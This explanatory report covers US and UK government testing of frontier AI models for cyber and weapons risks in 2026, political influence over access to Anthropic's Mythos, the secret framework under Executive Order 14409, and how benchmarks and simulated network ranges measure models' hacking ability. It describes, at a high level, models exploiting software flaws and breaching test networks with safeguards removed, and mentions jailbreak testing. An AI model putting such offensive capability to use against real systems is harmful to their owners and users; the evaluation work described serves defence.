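# Government security testing of commercial AI models and political influence over access decisions

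## What governments test and who decides on access

Governments test commercial AI models for abilities that matter to national security. They look mainly for skill in finding and exploiting software flaws, and for knowledge that would help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Britain and the United States set up specialist testing bodies in 2023. In 2026 the US government also began to intervene in decisions about who may use certain models, sometimes by order and sometimes by request. These decisions can cause a company to lose customers, or leave a bank without a tool that its attackers may soon have, so agencies, presidential advisers and companies all have reasons to try to influence them.

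### Models, weights and safeguards

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model drafts letters, writes software and finds security holes. The AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in *Project Glasswing* (2026) and attributed the model's hacking ability to its general strength in coding and reasoning. Because there is no separate hacking product to take off the market, officials worried about hacking have to restrict the whole model, the requests it will answer, or the people who may send them.

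A model consists of its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, and whoever holds the weights can run it. Developers of closed models keep the weights on computers that they or a cloud provider control. Users send requests over the internet and receive only the answers. Anthropic's first outside users could reach Mythos Preview through the company's own service or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Because every request passes through such a service, the developer can refuse a customer, watch for misuse or quickly cut off access. Developers don't have this control over open-weight models, which anyone can download, copy and modify. The White House told developers in August 2026 that its pre-release testing programme would exclude open-weight models, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). According to the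 same article, "access" for a government agency can mean using the company's service, running a copy inside a government system, or receiving the model to test the security of classified networks.

Developers add safeguards to a model by training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering out dangerous output, and monitoring what users do. A model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one, and a tester who has only the public version cannot easily tell. Developers therefore often give government testers versions with weaker safeguards or none, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology explained in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. To test the safeguards themselves, evaluators take the version that customers will get and try to jailbreak it, which means getting it to do what the safeguards should prevent. A very capable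 model with robust safeguards may be safer to sell than a weaker one that anybody can jailbreak. Developers can also vary the safeguards by customer. Since October 2026, Anthropic has let security professionals apply for three levels of access with less blocking than usual.

### Measuring, judging and deciding

Measuring what a model can do, judging whether the risk is acceptable, and deciding who gets access to the model are separate tasks, though people often conflate them in public debate.

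In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model solved 73% of its expert-level exercises, in which it had to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". The model also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. The testers had told it to attack and given it network access, and nobody was defending the simulated network. They concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but they could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. They advised organisations to keep their software patched, and made no recommendation on who should have the model.

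Whether such a risk is acceptable depends on facts that testing the model cannot establish, such as how well hospitals and banks defend themselves and how soon others will have a similar tool. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted that other companies would have comparable systems within months and that Chinese open-weight models would follow in a year to a year and a half. If Clark was right, withholding Mythos could give defenders some time but could not stop the capability from spreading. Officials could accept all the British results and still disagree about whether that time justified withholding the model.

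Decisions on access involve more than test results. In late April Anthropic proposed to let about 70 more organisations use Mythos, in addition to the roughly 50 that already could, and the White House objected. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that officials were concerned about security, and that some also feared Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without hampering the government's own use (Hindustan Times, *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*). A cyber evaluation can inform the security concern but not the concern about computing power, which the government has as a customer.

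### The American agencies

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department's NIST, does most of the publicly acknowledged testing. According to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency, leads the classified work. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026 to create a voluntary review of models before release, the NSA's director determines which models count as "covered frontier models" because of their cyber abilities. This requires judgement as well as measurement, since somebody has to choose the level of ability at which the government should take an interest. The NSA also wants to use the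 models itself. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted access to "all the models". Defense One cited New York Times reporting that the NSA was already trying out Mythos on the defences of US military networks and using it to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Because the NSA exploits flaws in foreign networks, it has its own interest in who else can find them.

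The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, protects civilian government networks. Its work under the order includes helping rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cyber tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury, whose concern is the financial system, leads a new clearinghouse that is to find and verify software flaws and co-ordinate repairs. The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also assigns the Treasury, CISA and the NSA to build the classified benchmark together. It does not name CAISI. The commerce secretary has a consulting role "through" the head of NIST, a qualification the White House added after the first draft, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order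 after postponement last month* (2026). In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) advised Congress that the proper roles for technical work such as benchmarking remained unclear.

The developer decides first who gets access, but two departments have formal powers to override or punish its choice. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can require a company to get a licence before it exports specified technology. The June order rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence for releasing models, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini pointed out that this does not limit export controls, and that a covered frontier model would be a strong candidate for them. The Pentagon, which the administration also calls the Department of War, can use its position as a large buyer to set terms, refuse to purchase, or designate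 a company a supply chain risk, as it did with Anthropic after the company refused to lift limits on military use.

The role of White House staff is less clearly defined. The main figures are Susie Wiles, the chief of staff; Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director; and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. Under the order, the agencies consult them, but it was the White House that objected to a wider release of Mythos, weeks before the order was issued.

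### From safety to security, 2023 to 2025

The UK's AI Safety Institute was the first national body of its kind. The government launched it on 2 November 2023 by making the existing Frontier AI Taskforce permanent. The institute had no power to forbid anything. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* explained at the time that it was not a regulator and would not make government policy. The United States and Singapore later set up their own bodies. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had placed inside NIST, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service noted that the agreements did not provide for publishing test results and did not cover other leading developers.

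Both governments dropped the word "safety" in 2025. On 14 February Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). His department said in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle added that the institute's work "won't change". The same press release announced a partnership between the government and Anthropic, whose products the government tested, on using AI in public services.

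The American change, on 3 June 2025, was more openly political. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been passed off as national security, and he turned the US institute into CAISI. The new centre was to lead unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, look for hidden behaviour in foreign models, and resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. CAISI thus evaluates American models and also defends the interests of the companies that make them. The two jobs can coexist, but readers of its findings have reason to keep both in mind.

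### How Mythos reached the White House

In the first year of Trump's second term, the administration favoured light regulation and testing remained a matter for specialists. That changed on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available.

Anthropic reported that in a few weeks Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws previously unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. In the kernel of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch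 partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in free usage so that they could find and repair their own flaws first.

Accounts differ on how far this was the company's own decision. Anthropic presented the limit as its choice but mentioned continuing talks with US officials. Three days later Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports the remark. It also reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to a meeting on the day of the announcement,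 to make sure they were preparing for Mythos and similar models.

Some in the industry suspected a marketing ploy. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had served as Trump's AI and crypto czar and often criticized Anthropic, considered the cyber threat "more on the real side" (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*). He also speculated that a shortage of computing power was one reason for the small release. The British test results independently support the claim of a real advance. They do not explain why Anthropic chose so few users, and caution and limited computing power may both have contributed.

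By mid-April the president's closest staff were dealing with Mythos. Wiles and Bessent met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April, while the company was still fighting the Pentagon in court. A Trump adviser told Axios that the complaints and "drama" had pushed the matter up to Wiles (*Scoop*, 2026). In late April the NSA and CAISI had the model but CISA, which defends civilian networks, did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). In early May, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) reported that concern over Mythos had helped prompt the White House to consider a formal review of new models.

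Mythos was exceptional only briefly. In February, AISI had estimated that AI cyber capability was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both beat that trend, and a newer version of Mythos then cleared all of AISI's attack simulations, as The Decoder reported in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Officials had improvised their response to a single model and now needed an approach that would work for many.

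### What counts as political influence

Political influence on an access decision means the effect of political aims, agency interests or private lobbying, as distinct from the security evidence. The term is neutral, since voters elect governments to decide how much risk to accept for the sake of innovation, and benchmark results alone cannot settle that question. Sacks and other White House advisers warned that overzealous testing could slow the spread of AI, while Cairncross and Bessent wanted to give security more weight. A president may legitimately adopt either position.

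Political influence is a problem when officials restrict or clear a model regardless of test results, or when companies with similar models and safeguards get different terms for reasons unrelated to risk. A political motive alone rarely proves either. The administration had criticised Anthropic for its ties to groups that fund liberal causes and for employing former Biden officials, so a political motive for the April objection is conceivable. But the White House was also working to give more federal agencies access to Mythos, and its security concern was plausible. Comparing the objection with how the White House handled equally capable rival models would provide stronger evidence.

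Secrecy makes that comparison hard. The threshold for a covered frontier model is classified, and the White House has also kept the voluntary framework private, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported. Developers may not learn how the NSA has assessed them. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected in Breaking Defense (2026) that being labelled this way "isn't voluntary at all". Fortune (2026) found that much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or which "trusted partners" would get them early.

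Companies also try to influence officials. OpenAI pressed them to preserve CAISI's power, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report published in Hindustan Times. One US official complained to Axios that Anthropic was successfully using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government".

### Main events of 2026

- February: Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products during its contract dispute with the Pentagon.
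- March: A federal judge, Rita Lin, blocks enforcement of that instruction.
- 7 April: Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and limits it to selected organisations.
- 17 April: Wiles and Bessent meet Amodei at the White House.
- Late April: The White House opposes Anthropic's plan to admit about 70 more organisations.
- Late April: The administration drops a former Anthropic researcher, Collin Burns, as head of CAISI within days of the appointment.
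- 5 May: CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- May: Trump postpones an order on frontier models that, in draft, sought access up to 90 days before release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).
- 2 June: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, with a shorter period of up to 30 days.
- 5 June: Trump issues a memorandum, NSPM-11, on faster use of AI by national security agencies.
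- June: Administration officials tell CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments.
- June: The administration issues an export order against two Anthropic models, and later lifts the restrictions.
- 3 August: The White House says its voluntary testing framework is complete, without publishing it.
- 4 August: Technology companies go to Washington to review the framework, as Forlini (2026) reported.
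- 27 August: The NSA's deputy director says the agency wants access to all models.
- 6 October: Anthropic opens three levels of cyber access to qualifying security professionals.

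## How the US government obtains models before release

US officials get commercial models before release through agreements that developers sign with CAISI or through the voluntary process under Executive Order 14409. No federal statute requires developers to use either. The CAISI agreements are older, and NIST has described them publicly. Officials have kept most of what followed the order secret.

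### The CAISI agreements

CAISI negotiates with one developer at a time. Its predecessor reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and on 5 May 2026 CAISI announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk reported in *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* that CAISI had by then renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST did not say which terms had changed.

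Developers give CAISI access to models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other agencies may join the evaluations and give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators can compare a model's output with classified information. CAISI can assess models after release as well.

NIST expects this work to prompt "voluntary product improvements" and to keep the government informed about AI capabilities and foreign competition. If CAISI finds that a model gives real help to someone building a weapon, it can warn the developer and other agencies. But NIST mentioned no power to delay a release, and under the agreements as NIST described them, the developer still decides whether to fix the problem and when to release the model.

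CAISI had carried out more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so it was using this route regularly. It is hard to conclude much more from the number because NIST did not say what share of the evaluations took place before release or how many different models they covered. Its announcement also includes no minimum period of access and no rule on which models a developer must offer, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company could withhold its most worrying model.

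In the same announcement, NIST called CAISI industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing. Four weeks later, the president chose other agencies to lead on cyber capabilities.

### The text of Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to build a classified test of models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework around it. The section covers cyber capabilities but not biological or chemical weapons, so its scope is narrower than CAISI's. The Federal Register text divides the work as follows.

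| Task | Who decides | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build the classified benchmark and design the voluntary framework | The treasury secretary; the secretary of war, through the NSA director; the homeland security secretary, through the CISA director | The White House chief of staff, through the national cyber director; the president's science and technology adviser; the commerce secretary, through the NIST director |
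| Designate a covered frontier model | The NSA director | The national cyber director; the science and technology adviser; the CISA director; others in the Department of War, as appropriate |
| Give the government early access | The developer | Nobody |
| Choose the trusted partners | The developer and the government together | Nobody |

The NSA director must consult others about a designation but need not follow their views. The director does not have to consult the Treasury, which helps design the benchmark, or the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. The law firm Ropes & Gray thought it significant that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, would make the final decision.

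It is less clear who sets the threshold. The three departments are to "determine the threshold", but the next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director. That could mean setting the threshold, finding that a particular model exceeds it, or both. Ropes & Gray and Defense One both took it to cover individual models.

The order's access period of up to 30 days ends on the date when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", though press accounts often describe it as up to 30 days before release. The public may have to wait longer, because the order doesn't limit how long those partners can have the model to themselves. David Sacks, who had objected to the 90 days in an earlier draft, welcomed the shorter period because developers could comply "without delaying new model releases", as Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role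 to NSA* (2026) reported. That holds if the government can test the model while the developer finishes its own preparations, and if the partners' period of exclusive access is short.

Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This only stops officials from citing Section 3 as their authority for a licence, and Section 5 expressly preserves their powers under other laws, such as export controls. Defense One's description of the clause as an explicit prohibition on mandatory licensing is therefore too broad. Under Section 5, the order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer who believed that officials had turned the framework into a licence would have to sue under some other law.

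### One model's path through the process

Suppose an American company has trained a closed model called Heron, which is very good at finding software flaws, and hopes to start selling it in two months.

The company first decides whether to approach the government. If it had planned to publish Heron's weights, it could not have joined the programme, because the White House excluded open-weight models in August. This was the officials' own choice, as the order does not distinguish between open and closed models. On the day of the exclusion, Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, told a security conference that the administration wanted the whole world to adopt American open-source AI, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The exclusion is odd from a security point of view, since nobody can recall a model once its weights are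 public.

If the company does ask for a determination, the government applies its benchmark. Officials chose the exercises and the threshold score and can revise both, so Heron could fall below the threshold one month and above it the next without any change to the model. Davis Wright Tremaine, another law firm, warned that classified thresholds would give the government some room to expand or narrow its reviews without public notice.

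The NSA director then decides whether Heron is a covered frontier model. Officials also decide how much to tell the company, since under the order they share assessments with developers only "as appropriate". The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Sen. Budd's office raised both this discretion and reports that CAISI had to stop publishing its findings. Koopman's objection that the label is not voluntary is strongest once Heron is on sale, because the NSA can then test it like any other customer. Before release, the NSA would normally need the company's help to test it.

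If the director designates Heron and the company agrees to early access, the two sides must still settle how many of the 30 days the government will use, which agencies will see the model, and what they may do with it. The order calls for conditions on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use, but does not require that access be used only for testing. Ropes & Gray advised developers to scrutinise these terms before opting in.

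The trusted partners come next. The order gives two aims for choosing them, "secure innovation" and better cybersecurity for critical infrastructure. It contains no selection criteria and no procedure for settling a disagreement, for example if the company favours its best customers and officials prefer power companies or defence contractors.

A lawsuit over the framework produced some evidence of how this works in practice. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises an index of the withheld records, which the government produced on 30 October. The index lists 28 messages to AI developers, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that identify trusted partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model. The government said the names came from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director.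 So it appears that developers propose customers and officials approve them, which gives the government something close to a veto. The order gives the office that receives the lists only a consulting role. The earliest message also predates the finished framework by five weeks, so officials were clearing customers before they had completed the rules.

After the partners have had access to Heron, the company can put it on general sale. The order does not set a standard the model must meet or require approval before release. Officials alarmed by their findings must persuade the company to wait or use a power from outside the order.

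### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that officials briefed a wider group of companies, including Nvidia, the next day. People familiar with the plans told Semafor that even the largest developers had not seen the details before that meeting (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. Davis Wright Tremaine had expected CAISI to play a meaningful part in the new reviews because so much of the government's technical expertise is there.

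At the briefing, officials told the companies that they would not publish the framework. They also promised a public event to promote it later that month, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. The order classifies only the benchmarking, not the framework, but it does not require publication. A White House official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified.

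The nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request on 7 August for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of those involved, and sued on 1 September. The White House science office soon released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost everything blacked out. In late October the administration refused to produce the key documents, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

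The October index shows that the framework is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government withheld all of it, along with 53 other pages, and said it could not separate out any part for release. One of its grounds was that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This appears to conflict with the official's remark in August, unless officials classified the document later or the remark did not refer to the framework itself. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds by early November.

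Some of this secrecy has reasonable grounds. A developer who knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it, and customer lists are commercially sensitive. Neither reason obviously applies to rules on how long the government may keep a model or which agencies may use it. The administration could publish such rules without disclosing customers or test scores.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy also disputes the legal basis, arguing in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) that the administration had acted without "legal authority of any kind". The only record the government cited on this point is a 24 May draft of the executive order, which it also withheld. Allen's argument is weak if the framework is as voluntary as its title suggests, since a president needs little authority to invite companies to share a product. It is much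 stronger if a company cannot give a customer early access until an official has approved that customer.

Companies outside the briefings have to decide whether to join a programme whose terms they cannot read. Semafor reported that industry figures worried these companies would not opt in, which would defeat the framework's purpose. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that the big companies had read the rules while open-source developers had largely missed the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right was asking for the rules to be published. Critics described in Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, feared that the government was quietly deciding who gets a head start. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that the public would learn neither the evaluation criteria nor the reasoning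 behind the results.

### The NSA's wish for "all the models"

Under the order, the NSA can expect early access only to covered frontier models, for a limited time and with the developer's consent. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, wants much broader access, to "all the models". A presidential directive from June also supports broader access. Defense One reported that the directive instructs intelligence and defence agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with industry and to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay.

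The NSA can pursue much of this through ordinary purchases. In August, for example, a month after OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to the public, federal customers gained access to them through a service that had passed the government's security review for cloud products. But the NSA both wants to use the models and decides which ones are covered. A developer negotiating over early access may struggle to tell whether a request is for testing or for the agency's own operations, and the order does not require the NSA to separate the two.

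Kosiba did not name any companies or say whether any had given the NSA an unreleased model. Defense One concluded that the remarks did not establish that the pre-release programme was fully operational. The October index suggests that at least the selection of trusted partners was working by then, but it does not show that the NSA has ever used a designation to obtain a model for its own purposes.

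### Whether "voluntary" holds in practice

A voluntary process becomes compulsory in practice when refusing would harm a company so much that no sensible company would refuse. The two law firms identified different ways this harm could arise, even without a penalty in the order.

Ropes & Gray expected the market and the courts to put pressure on developers to submit their models. It said that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to become "de facto standards of care", meaning the conduct expected of a responsible company. If most developers submit their models and one does not, and criminals then use that company's model in an attack, its lawyers will have to explain why it skipped a review that its competitors accepted. This pressure does not depend on threats from officials. The firm drew a comparison with California's certification scheme for companies that sell AI to the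 state, which can influence what other buyers expect.

Davis Wright Tremaine was more concerned about the officials, and asked whether they might use the early-access period to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions. A company with a launch date and an unfinished review would find it hard to contest a request to add a safeguard or change its list of partners.

Section 3(c) does not resolve either warning, because neither depends on a formal licence. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, went further, telling Semafor that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime". The Next Web similarly argued that classified benchmarks, undisclosed thresholds and a 30-day preview together amounted to a gate that companies could not publicly evaluate or challenge. According to Lawfare, this worry was already among the objections to the draft order in May,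 before the framework existed.

These are mostly predictions based on incentives. Neither law firm cited a developer that officials had punished for staying out, and both wrote before the framework was complete. Better evidence came later, when the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting. A senior US official described this as the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic did not give the British institute Claude Mythos 5.1. It announced that only a group of US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the government to widen access.

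The order does not cover withholding a model from an allied government's testers. An official who calls it "policy" for the US to test every frontier model first is treating the review as more than an offer. But the reports do not mention a threat. The practice was also not uniform, since the British institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Anthropic had already faced an export order and a Pentagon ban that year, so it had more reason than most companies to avoid another dispute.

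A separate voluntary accord does not give the government access to models, but it became more demanding when companies accepted deadlines a little over two months after it was signed. Technology companies signed the White House accord, which covers internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, on 29 September. It had no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). On 3 December officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to set dates. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported.

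A large developer of closed models can lawfully refuse, but doing so would probably hurt its business, especially if it also sells to the government or may need an export licence. A compulsory licence would also bind developers of open-weight models, whom the programme leaves out, and small companies that were never invited, so "de facto licensing" describes at most the treatment of a few leading firms.

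Cairncross defended the lack of fixed rules at the security conference in August, saying that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" completing its own process and calling for a "flexible, adaptable structure" instead. Rules on advanced AI do go out of date quickly, but a flexible structure depends heavily on the people who run it. Late in 2026, the White House replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer (Hindustan Times, *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*). The order gave developers no way to hold Davies to any understanding they had reached with Cairncross about their partners or launch dates.

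## What the security tests measure and how far a result goes

The benchmark and threshold behind Executive Order 14409 are secret, but CAISI and AISI have published some of their own evaluations. These show how testers arrive at a score and how much that score depends on their choices.

### Question sets

The easiest test to run is an exam. Testers send a model hundreds of questions and score the answers automatically. In 2024, AISI described this as a common way to assess capabilities quickly. One such exam, GPQA Diamond, has multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that experts answer correctly and most non-experts get wrong. The score is the percentage of correct answers.

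Exams don't test whether a model can use its knowledge, for example to work out why an experiment failed or to operate hacking tools for several hours. The best models also now score so highly that some exams barely distinguish between them. The table gives results in per cent from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which evaluates a Chinese open-weight model. The first row is an exam and the other two are hacking tests.

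| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

All four models scored within five points of each other on the science exam, but Mythos Preview scored more than two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. An official who saw only the exam results would have little reason to treat those two models differently.

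The wording of the instructions also affects scores. For mathematics questions, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai, GLM-5.2's developer, and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

### Isolated hacking tasks

In an isolated hacking task, the model gets tools and a single target. CTF-Archive contains 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges from a training platform at Arizona State University, and the score is the share that the model solves. ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. The benchmark's 16 milestones range from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code on the target, and CAISI reports the percentage that the model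 reaches.

Under this rule, a model can earn a respectable score without completing a single attack. In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives it 32% on ExploitBench. This does not mean that Kimi K3 succeeds in a third of its attacks, because it did not reach the most serious milestone, running its own code, in any of the 41 tasks. The most capable models reached that milestone in 20 of the 41 on average.

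Isolated tasks are easy to repeat and compare, but the testers have already done part of an attacker's work by choosing the target. In ExploitBench, the patch also shows the model roughly where the flaw is. The security company Irregular runs a more demanding test, FrontierCyber, in which models look for previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top "Elite" category.

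### Simulated networks attacked from start to finish

A cyber range is a simulated network of computers and services that a model must work through to reach a goal. AISI's April test of Mythos Preview used a range called "The Last Ones", which has about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Testers count how many of its 32 steps a model completes and how often it finishes. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished in 1 of 10 attempts, while the two strongest models finished in 6 and 7 of 10.

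Ranges test whether a model can keep a plan going and recover from mistakes, which isolated tasks cannot do. But "The Last Ones" has no security staff or defensive software, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. Its designers also built in a route for the attacker to find. UK AISI and CAISI therefore limited their conclusion from Kimi K3's one success to small, weakly defended networks. AISI had reached the same conclusion about Mythos Preview in April.

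### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a range without a planted route, and published the test results on 1 December 2026 in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the American security company SpecterOps helped to build it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its security design. The corporate, management and research parts of the network each have their own system of accounts and permissions. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and software monitors the network for malicious activity.

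Each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login for it. The model's goal was to obtain the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the research network's administrator account. AISI gave it no other guidance.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 that finished, and a fault in the testing infrastructure cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The "five hours" in many headlines is the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.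 AISI also saw the models form hypotheses about the defences, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools, behaviour that its earlier ranges had not produced.

The result has several limits. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and that the version of GPT-6.2 Astra it tested from 10 to 13 November was not yet on sale. The network had no human defenders and no AI system responding to the intrusion. Its machines lacked the latest security updates, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets because the feature worked badly with the simulation software. The network also ran entirely on the fictional company's own computers, whereas most organisations now rely partly on cloud services.

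A more serious problem was a misconfigured router, which let the models pass off their connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. In a statement quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI acknowledged that the models had begun from "a position of assumed compromise". The runs therefore show what the models can do once they are partly inside a hardened network, but are much weaker evidence of whether they can get in. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

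AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. Better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve on what the models did alone. The result is therefore a minimum for their ability under similar conditions, but not for their success against a real company, which may have security staff on watch and no faulty router. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees.

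### Studies of how much a model helps a person

AISI did not measure how much either model would help a human attacker. That requires a different design, often called an uplift study, in which researchers give volunteers the same task but let only half of them use the model. The rest use ordinary tools such as a search engine. The researchers then measure the model's contribution by comparing how many people in each group finish, how long they take, or how experts grade their work.

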